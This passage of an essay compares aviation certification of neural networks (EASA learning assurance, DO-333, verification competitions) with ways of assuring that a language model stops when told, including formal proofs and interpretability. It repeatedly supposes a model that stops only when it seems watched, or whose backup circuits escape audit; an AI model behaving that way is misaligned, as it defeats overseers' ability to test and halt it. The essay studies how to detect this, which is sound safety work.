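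EASA gives a classical example:

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the network is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that networks of the same design could fit perfectly however they were labelled. A very flexible network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

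If *d* = 1,000, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln(2*n*/*d*) is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the numerator is about 5,300. Dividing by 100,000 gives 0.053, and the square root is 0.23. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training examples could therefore be wrong on up to 24% of cases in use. Narrowing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 million examples. Most useful networks are far more flexible than this one, and EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

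In the meantime EASA accepts bounds that are calculated from the test set and do not depend on the network's flexibility. In a standard version, the error rate in use exceeds the rate on *n* test examples by less than √[ln(1/δ) / 2*n*], again with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, 15,000 test images are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point. If the network misjudges 150 of them, its error rate in use is below 2% at 95% confidence.

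This is a respectable result for an advisory tool, but it has the same statistical limits as any other test. Even if the network made no errors on the 15,000 images, the 3/*n* rule would support only an error rate below 2 in 10,000. That bound applies only if the test images are a random sample of the conditions in service. Learning assurance mostly helps with this condition, because it gives reviewers records they can use to judge whether the sample was fair. The bound also limits only the average error, so if 1% of landings took place at night, a network could misjudge every one of them and still be 99% accurate.

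### Covering the domain in place of the code

An average can hide poor performance in part of the operational design domain, which is one reason to check that tests reach every part of it. EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into a grid of boxes, and counting the examples in each box. Ten parameters with four intervals each make more than a million boxes. For the final check on performance tests, EASA therefore proposes covering every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

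Like MC/DC, testing every pair of conditions takes fewer tests than testing every combination, but it can miss some failures. A network might handle low sun on a wet runway, low sun on worn paint, and worn paint on a wet runway, but fail when all three conditions occur together.

A more important difference is that domain coverage measures tests against a list that people wrote, while structural coverage measures them against the program itself and can therefore reveal code that no one thought to ask about. If the network responds to the hangar and nobody listed nearby buildings as a parameter, the tests can cover the whole domain without anyone noticing that response. EASA accepts that no one can list every possible background in an image, and it expects that judging completeness will take extensive expert work.

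Ordinary structural coverage would not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Domain coverage is a good way to find gaps in the tests, but it does not reveal unintended behaviour, which is the other purpose of structural coverage.

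### Where the rules stand

EASA does not yet rely on learning assurance where failure would be most serious. Under Issue 02, it will at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, because experience is limited and there is still no accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives. Networks that learn without labelled examples may go no higher than level D, and all networks must stop learning before approval. EASA also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. If it counted two networks as one component, this rule would exclude the method Dmitriev and colleagues used to reach level C by combining two level D networks.

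The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, goes no further. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are writing it together. It uses the same W shape and idea of learning assurance. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

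EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. According to EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, which would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, had not yet appeared either. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, had reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

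EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. According to EASA's announcement, the additions include more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from scores instead of from correct answers. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page still lists the document as a proposal. As of December 2026, Issue 02 remains EASA's latest finished guidance, and neither the standard nor the rules are final.

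### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA started with particular applications and put off general rules. When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA and the applicant can use a document called an issue paper to agree on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used this procedure for a neural network. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

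The network performs a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude for the aircraft. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, and Collins replaced it with a compact network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so a bad one should at worst waste fuel or add a little work, and the function is at level D. Collins and the FAA chose it so they could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

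Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence. It described the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training. It also reported tests of whether the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which is a method for using this evidence to satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper recording the method, which applies to several FAA standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA made no concession for the network being only one part of a larger piece of software.

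The FAA's approval is a real precedent because the regulator accepted that evidence about data, training and performance can support approval of a network whose weights nobody can trace to requirements. But the FAA approved the method, and equipment that uses it needs separate approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no figures for the network's size or accuracy, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the method was.

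The task was also unusually favourable because the original algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so engineers could generate as much training and test data as they wanted. EASA calls such a network a surrogate model and adds an objective to establish how accurate the original is. In an academic study at the same level, the first version of Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign classifier had no such reference algorithm. People had to decide what each image showed, and the range of possible images was far harder to describe than a few numbers for weight, wind and altitude.

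Both cases were easier because DO-178C requires little at level D. That level omits the objectives for low-level tracing and structural coverage, which Dmitriev and colleagues could justify at level C only by pointing to a second network. Success at level D is therefore good evidence that regulators can handle the new kinds of data and records, but weak evidence that such data and records can replace the review of a design.

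### Evidence about the process or the product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts more emphasis on how developers produce a network than on evaluating the network they deploy. The FAA would prefer applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely outputs match the data, the expected error and the statistical confidence in it, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

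SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation indirectly answers much of this objection. It describes the standard as performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data and process. The usual hazard analysis still comes first, and if it puts the component above level C, the developer cannot use the standard. The presentation treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

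The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a bad network, but measurements of the finished network can also mislead a reviewer who has no records of the process. Paul and colleagues' images, for instance, came from a simulated camera at one frame per second. If a developer put alternate frames into the training and test sets, each test image would be nearly identical to a training image, and the measured error would be much too low. A reviewer could detect this from the data records, but not from the network and its score alone.

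The FAA's list is weaker on unintended behaviour than it looks, because it defines the term as what the model does with inputs outside its operational design domain. Judging position from a hangar would not count, since it happens on inputs inside that domain. None of the characteristics covers why the network gives its answers, so a network that was right for the wrong reason could satisfy them all until the hangar was demolished.

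### Overarching properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. A developer would argue that the product has three "overarching properties". Intent means the behaviour engineers have defined is what people need. Correctness means the product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond what the definition requires does no unacceptable harm. The developer would choose the evidence instead of meeting a list of objectives, and would have to defend the reasoning that connects that evidence to each property.

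Paul and colleagues had already tried this on a level D case, and in their 2026 report they try it on a much harder one. They assume the runway network is at level A, because steering off the runway could be catastrophic. Their design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds a separate unit that filters out abnormal images and passes the rest to a network. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot, with or without a human who can override it.

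Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network. In ordinary code, an engineer can identify the parts that aren't required and work out what they might do. No one can separate a network's required weights from the rest, so the argument has to be about what a wrong output could lead to and what else in the aircraft would prevent the harm. The filter helps by withholding some misleading estimates. On this task, though, Paul and colleagues class the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic too, and fog could affect every camera at once.

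The example also shows that these arguments still depend on the kind of evidence that learning assurance produces. The training images all came from a simulated camera on the right wing, at one runway, but the proposed system has cameras in two other places. A review of the data against the operational design domain would reveal this mismatch immediately. It is forgivable in a hypothetical case, and Paul and colleagues say that the approach needs more work. They offer a better way to organise an argument about a network, but the argument for level A still needs evidence that nobody has yet shown how to obtain.

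### What a language model lacks

The first thing missing for R, the requirement to stop, is a bounded operational design domain. The inputs to the cruise-level function are a few quantities with known limits. A language model's input is text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ possible messages ten fragments long. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a set of parameters that captures how the meaningful ones differ from one another.

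A developer could still write a partial list for R: who gives the instruction, in what language, how far the task has progressed, and which tools the model is using. Testing every pair of these would be much better than testing whatever came to mind. But if the list omits supervision, a model that stops only when people seem to be watching can pass tests that cover the entire stated domain. EASA's process would usefully open the list to review, but it could not show that the list was complete.

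The data are a further difficulty. Each image in the runway network's training set can be there because of a stated requirement, but most of a language model's training text was written for other purposes and included because it was available. The developer can trace R to the later training examples in which a model stops when told, and from those to a model version. No record shows what the model learned about stopping from millions of stories, manuals and arguments, and it is disputed how far the later examples determine its disposition to stop. With so much text, it is also hard to establish that a test scenario is absent from the training data.

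Reusing a trained model exposes another gap, because EASA's rules require the developer to identify the functions that the new application does not need and prepare to deactivate them. An airline that adopted a general-purpose language model to schedule maintenance would need a list of everything else the model can do, from writing software to persuading people, and a reliable way to disable those functions. Nobody can supply that list. The airline could deny the model access to tools as a safeguard, but this would not provide evidence about the model.

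Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to teach language models good conduct. The proposed Issue 03 would bring it into EASA's guidance, but EUROCAE does not plan to publish its analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning until mid-2027. Ryan reports that language models were still a research topic at EASA's conference in September 2026.

Parts of learning assurance would transfer to R today. Developers can fix the weights before release, keep a record of the examples that bear on stopping, hold test scenarios out of training, and repeat the tests whenever they compress a model so that it costs less to run. If a model then ignored an instruction to stop, investigators could find out whether its training or tests had included anything similar. If they had not, developers could add the missing case and retrain, but they would still not know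 what in the retrained model made it stop.

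## The view that properties of the finished network can be proved

If a developer could prove that a retrained model stops whenever it should, they would have less need to know what makes it stop. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including combinations nobody thought to test. For example, if a model stops only under supervision and the set includes unsupervised conversations, any sound attempt to prove R will fail, even if nobody suspected that supervision mattered.

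If such proofs were available, engineers would not need coverage measures to judge whether they had tested enough. They might not need to understand the network either. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for understanding because testing cannot rule out rare failures, but a proof can rule them out for the inputs it covers. Supporters of this view check the finished network directly against the requirement, so they can accept that nobody will ever trace a weight to it.

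### What a proof can replace in aviation

Aviation regulators already accept proofs about ordinary software. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, explains how developers can use formal analysis in place of some testing. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain the drafting group's reasoning. They point out that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify that something always or never happens, whereas a proof sometimes can. R is a requirement of that kind. DO-333 still requires some testing of the compiled program.

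*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses such proofs. An engineer writes a low-level requirement as a logical statement about a function's inputs and outputs. A programmer writes the function, and a theorem prover then tries to show that the code satisfies the statement for every permitted input. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions with these proofs on the A380, A350 and A400M, which took less effort overall.

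Because structural coverage cannot show whether a proof is sufficient, DO-333 replaces it with four activities, which are much harder to carry out for a trained network:

| Activity | Ordinary code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cover each requirement | Prove it for all inputs and justify every assumption | Possible if the requirement is precise and the network manageable |
| Complete the requirements | Specify an output for every input condition | Possible if a table or formula gives the right answers |
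| Check the data flow | Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Usually uninformative, because most outputs depend on every input |
| Find extraneous code | Review the code for anything no requirement calls for | No separate parts for a reviewer to match with requirements |

Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. A proof can replace coverage as evidence that a network meets a given requirement, but it does not replace the search for unintended behaviour, because it leaves open what else the network might do.

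### How a verifier handles a network

Many verifiers work on networks of rectified linear neurons. Such a neuron is off when its total is negative, and outputs zero. It is on when its total is positive, and passes the total on unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication by constants and addition, and standard methods can find the largest possible output. A verifier could in principle check every pattern of on and off neurons, but *n* neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, so a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

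Bounds make it unnecessary to check most of these cases. For example, a network might have one input, *x*, which ranges from −1 to 1, and two neurons, which compute *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). The output is *y* = *a* + *b*, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5, because the method allows *a* and *b* to equal 1 at the same time, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

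The verifier can then split on the first neuron. If that neuron is on, *x* is between 0 and 1, so *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If it is off, *x* is between −1 and 0, so *a* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. The requirement holds in both cases, so the verifier does not need to split on the second neuron.

The verifier can avoid even that split by using better bounds. Over this range *a* is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and shows that *y* is at most 1. If the requirement had been that *y* never exceeds 0.9, the verifier could have returned *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

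In larger networks these straight-line bounds become looser from layer to layer. The verifier then splits on a neuron that could be either on or off, recalculates the bounds, and repeats. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine bounding and splitting. The number of splits can still grow exponentially. One set of problems in the competition encodes logic puzzles called 3-SAT as small networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

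### Proofs and counterexamples in collision avoidance

Collision avoidance suits verification because the inputs are a few numbers and engineers can write down what counts as dangerous. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the region in which each piece of advice to the pilot is safe. They then used a verifier to check whether a network that compressed a table of such advice ever gave a piece of advice outside its safe region. The verifier found thousands of cases in which it did.

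A proof about single pieces of advice does not show how an encounter ends. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combJulian's bounds on the network's output with a calculation of every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft moved within stated limits. Under those limits, networks for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres were both proved safe. With looser limits, some encounters could become unsafe. The proof therefore depends on pilots and aircraft staying within the limits, and someone has to justify that assumption separately. The University of York's guide for developers, *Verification of the learned model*, lists such assumptions about the environment as a difficulty for every verification method.

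Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used a verifier called Marabou to analyse a network from the flight-tested system described earlier. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation, without a table of right answers. It had eight inputs, two layers of 64 neurons, and one output that set how fast the aircraft turned, up to three degrees a second.

As expected, the network always turned its own aircraft away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But in five of the six typical encounters they examined, including a head-on approach, Marabou found inputs for which the network did not behave as expected. They also measured how stable the network's decisions were around five chosen inputs. Around one of them, a small disturbance could change a strong left turn into a right turn.

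The most serious unintended behaviour occurred at the minimum permitted distance of 2,000 metres, where the network did not turn away from an incoming aircraft. To look for such cases, the engineers had to express "the distance is shrinking" in a form Marabou could handle. They assumed equal speeds and an intruder on the right, and counted right turns as positive. The distance then shrinks if the turn over the next second is larger than the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own. They excluded cases in which no permitted turn could help, but still found violations at every intruder angle they tried. The simulations probably rarely reached the minimum distance, so the network had little training there.

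This is good evidence that verification can find unintended behaviour in a real network, and engineers can add the counterexamples to the training data. But Marabou found the failure because the engineers had a rule about minimum distance to check. If they had left that rule out, proving all the other rules would not have revealed the failure.

### How large a network can be

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on problems with fixed time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or by counterexample. Its results on three sets of problems show why there is no single answer to how large a verifiable network can be:

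| Network | Parameters | Inputs each proof must cover | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with every colour value free to change by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | One image, with one or more pixels altered slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

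Parameters are the weights and added constants. The network in the last row is large, with 138 million parameters, but each of its 18 proofs covers only slight changes to a single image. The collision-avoidance proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters, and are closer to verifying a requirement in DO-333's sense. Proofs remain difficult for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, including large ones with billions of parameters. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and the winner still left more than a third of those problems unsettled.

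The verifiers must also be correct. Moy and Ledinot note that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but nobody knows the correct answers to those, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to a limit. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers want every tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

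### Proofs that use an explanation

Understanding a network can also make a proof about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They studied the weights and found a simple mechanism. The network attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most.

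Checking all 16.8 million possible lists takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) operations and gives the network's true average accuracy, 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the results to bound the network's performance on the rest. The proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. An even shorter proof, which uses more of the network's mechanism, takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70%.

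The guarantee falls because the explanation is incomplete. Some of what the weights do looks like noise, and a proof must assume that these unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. One variant with a cruder bound on the unexplained parts guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the number of components, which is discouraging for large models. Their proofs also concern average accuracy, so even a 95.3% guarantee would be much too weak for R if the remaining 4.7% could include every case in which stopping mattered.

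Understanding a network is therefore still useful for proving its properties. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations of networks, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues have since applied proof to explanations of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found that two of its attention heads, components that select which words to draw information from, both detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the text were changed slightly. They succeeded for one head on all 60 test sentences, but for the other on only one sentence. The proofs for these heads, which are in the model's first layer,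 are complete, while results for deeper layers rely on an error estimate from samples. The proofs also do not extend to any other wording of the sentence, because even the larger changes covered only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word.

### Proving the requirement to stop

A proof of R would need a precisely defined set of inputs, and "every conversation containing an authorised instruction to stop" is not precisely defined. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) considers the simplest substitute, all texts up to some length, and concludes that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text. A verifier that reads the weights could handle many texts together, as such verifiers do with images, but someone would still have to describe the set compactly. The paper proposes approximating the model with a weighted automaton,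 a simpler machine that mathematicians know how to analyse. Its construction covers a transformer with one layer.

The other difficulty is that nobody can state R mathematically, and faster computers would not change that. "That's enough for today" may or may not be an instruction to stop, depending on the conversation. Whether the speaker is authorised depends on facts outside the text, such as who is on duty. "Work against" is no easier to define, as with the note in the shared folder. Brown and colleagues require a review to show that the formal statement is at least as strict as the informal requirement, and warn that this may be hard if the two differ too much in meaning. Developers could train a second network to judge whether a model had complied with R, and then try to prove that the judge would always approve, but such a proof would not rule out violations that the judge wrongly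 approved.

Supporters of verification can reply that parts of R are precise enough to prove. Suppose a stop button inserts one fixed message, and conventional software lets only authorised people press it. The narrower property to prove is that the model's most probable next output after this message is always the marker that ends its turn. Every term in this property has an exact meaning, and a proof over a broad set of conversations would rule out a model that responded to the button only when watched. However, no current verifier could produce such a proof for a large language model, and the proof is unnecessary for this property because the button could simply trigger an ordinary shutdown switch.

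Proof is more useful where ordinary code cannot do the job, such as recognising an instruction that people phrase in their own words. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar problem that verifiers can already handle. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so a chatbot must recognise the question. The researchers who proposed the problem generated rewordings of many such questions and used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. For each question, they took the smallest box containing all its rewordings. The verifier then had to determine whether a small network with 128 hidden neurons classified every point in the box correctly. Together with a similar set of medical queries, this made 1,080 boxes. The best tools settled all of them, proving that the network was correct throughout 418 and refuting this for the other 662.

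A developer could do the same for ways of saying "stop" and connect the classifier to an ordinary shutdown mechanism. For some groups of phrasings, the proof would be stronger evidence than any number of tests. But a new phrasing could fall outside every box, and the proof would not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Some of the counterexamples might not correspond to any real sentence. Above all, the proof would cover only the classifier, which is part of a guard, and would leave the second half of R unproved.

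## The view that interpretability can recover a design from the weights

A code review, unlike a proof, does not need an exact statement of the property being checked. Someone who knows roughly what "stop when told" means can read the part of a program that handles stop instructions and judge whether it does the right thing. Interpretability researchers, who explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, hope to make weights readable in the same way. On this view, training has produced a mechanism in the weights. If researchers can describe that mechanism, reviewers can compare it with the requirements and look for anything extra, as they would with an engineer's design.

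Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

A scan is a more modest aim than a design review because it can be very useful and still miss things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the more ambitious aim of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2026 forum post by testingthewaters, quotes an early comparison with turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Only a complete specification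 could replace the design documents that reviewers of a network lack.

### From neurons to features

Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time. Amodei recounts that they found a neuron in image networks that detected cars and drew on neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. Some neurons in language models were equally clear, but most seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

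The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of activations, so that one neuron serves many concepts. Researchers call these concepts features. For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative could represent three features like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop | 1 | 0 |
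| Last step of a recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Railway timetable | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the results and setting any negative total to zero. An instruction to stop gives a total of 1 for its own row and −0.5 for each of the others, so only that feature registers. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If a text contains both a recipe and a timetable, their contributions add up to activations of −1 and 0, and each feature registers at half strength. If all three are present, their contributions cancel and none registers.

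Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, write the general case as *h* = *Ws* + ξ, where *h* is the list of activations, *W* is a table like the one above, *s* is the strengths of the features, and ξ is noise. There are more features than activations, and researchers can observe only *h*.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to work backwards from *h*. It converts *h* into a long list *f* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

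‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers, or an AI model working for them, then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

Amodei mentions features for hedging or hesitating and for kinds of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier commercial model. Such features are often much easier to understand than neurons, but it is harder to show that the network uses them. Wang and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can locate the features relevant to safety with as small an error as desired. However, they assume that the autoencoder already gives each concept its own feature, with little mixing, and a reviewer would need someone to show that this is true.

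### From features to circuits

A circuit is a group of features or neurons, with the connections between them, that together carry out a step of the computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

Researchers can show such steps in an attribution graph. To build one, they replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation, made of features, and run it on one prompt. They then draw an arrow from each active feature to the features it influenced, labelled with the size of the influence. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that these graphs have produced circuits for various behaviours in commercial models. But the graphs do not fully explain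 what determines which words attention heads draw on. The connections between features that hold across all prompts are also noisy, so researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time.

Researchers check a circuit by intervening in it. They can switch off a part (ablation) or copy activations from one run of the network into another. They can also strengthen a feature. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and the resulting version of Claude kept bringing up the bridge. If the Dallas circuit is right, replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

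Each of these methods has a rough counterpart in ordinary software development:

| Interpretability result | Nearest counterpart | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| List of features | Data dictionary, which gives the meaning of each variable | Evidence that the list is complete |
| Circuit | Low-level requirements and source code | The range of inputs over which the circuit holds |
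| Attribution graph | Log of a single run | The same for every other run |
| Ablation or replacement | Tests that one condition can change an outcome by itself, as in MC/DC | A list of all the conditions |

Even a complete set of circuits would show only how the network works, not why anyone wanted it to work that way. If reviewers wrote low-level requirements by reading circuits, they would turn every accident of training into a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues warned about the same mistake in writing tests from code. DO-178C's rule for derived requirements would be a better guide. Reviewers could treat each recovered mechanism as an addition that no one requested, and pass it to the engineers who assess hazards.

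### Tracing the requirement to stop

Suppose researchers propose that a few hundred neurons in a model implement R. Before a reviewer could accept those neurons as the link between R and the weights, the researchers would have to show that they are:

- sufficient, meaning that the model still stops when told if everything else is frozen;
- necessary, meaning that the model fails to stop if only these neurons are disabled;
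- dedicated, meaning that they do nothing except what R requires.

The reviewer would also need to know what the neurons respond to. If they detect supervision, they could be necessary and sufficient in every supervised trial, and the network could still violate R when unsupervised.

Superposition complicates all of these conditions. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 seems sufficient because it carries the whole signal when an instruction to stop appears alone. If the conversation also contains a recipe, the signal falls to half strength, and if it contains a timetable as well, the signal disappears. Researchers who froze the rest of the network would remove this interference and miss the failure.

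Neuron 1 also seems necessary, since the stop signal disappears without it. But disabling it weakens the recipe feature as well, from 1 to 0.75. In a real model, disabling shared neurons might prevent stopping only because the model could no longer follow the conversation. Neuron 1 is not dedicated, because it serves all three features.

Backup mechanisms are a different problem, because researchers have to discover them in a trained network, whereas aircraft engineers design and document theirs. Suppose either of two parts, P and Q, can make the model stop. If researchers disable only one, the other takes over, so each looks unnecessary. They could find the pair by disabling two parts at a time, but a thousand candidate parts make 499,500 pairs, and a third part might also be able to stop the model. P is sufficient, but a reviewer who accepted it as the implementation of R would have no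 reason to examine Q, which might respond to something other than authority. Q might also do an unrelated job until P fails, so studying it in normal operation would not reveal its role in stopping the model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence on both problems. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, as one would expect if the model had backups. However, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a mechanism can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This is encouraging, but they studied facts, and a disposition such as deference could be harder to read.

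They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. It can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John, so a reviewer relying on it would have missed what the neuron does.

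Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, Cammarata finds that neurons mostly come to detect new things related to what they already detected. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

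Cammarata counts the strong positive and strong negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in the same reporting, regards it as little more than a hunch.

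Other results support a weaker version of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from an autoencoder, and used the neurons to trace circuits directly. This would remove one source of error, the possibility that the autoencoder describes the network incorrectly. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that combinations of neurons explained AlexNet, an older image network, more completely and more understandably than single neurons did.

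It would help R a great deal if Cammarata were right, but a neuron with several related functions is still not dedicated to one of them. A neuron that detects stop instructions might also respond to red traffic lights and the ends of stories. In ordinary programs, many requirements may depend on one square-root routine, and reviewers accept this because the documents list every use. They could accept a shared neuron on the same terms, but someone would have to produce a complete list of its uses.

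### A network trained to be readable

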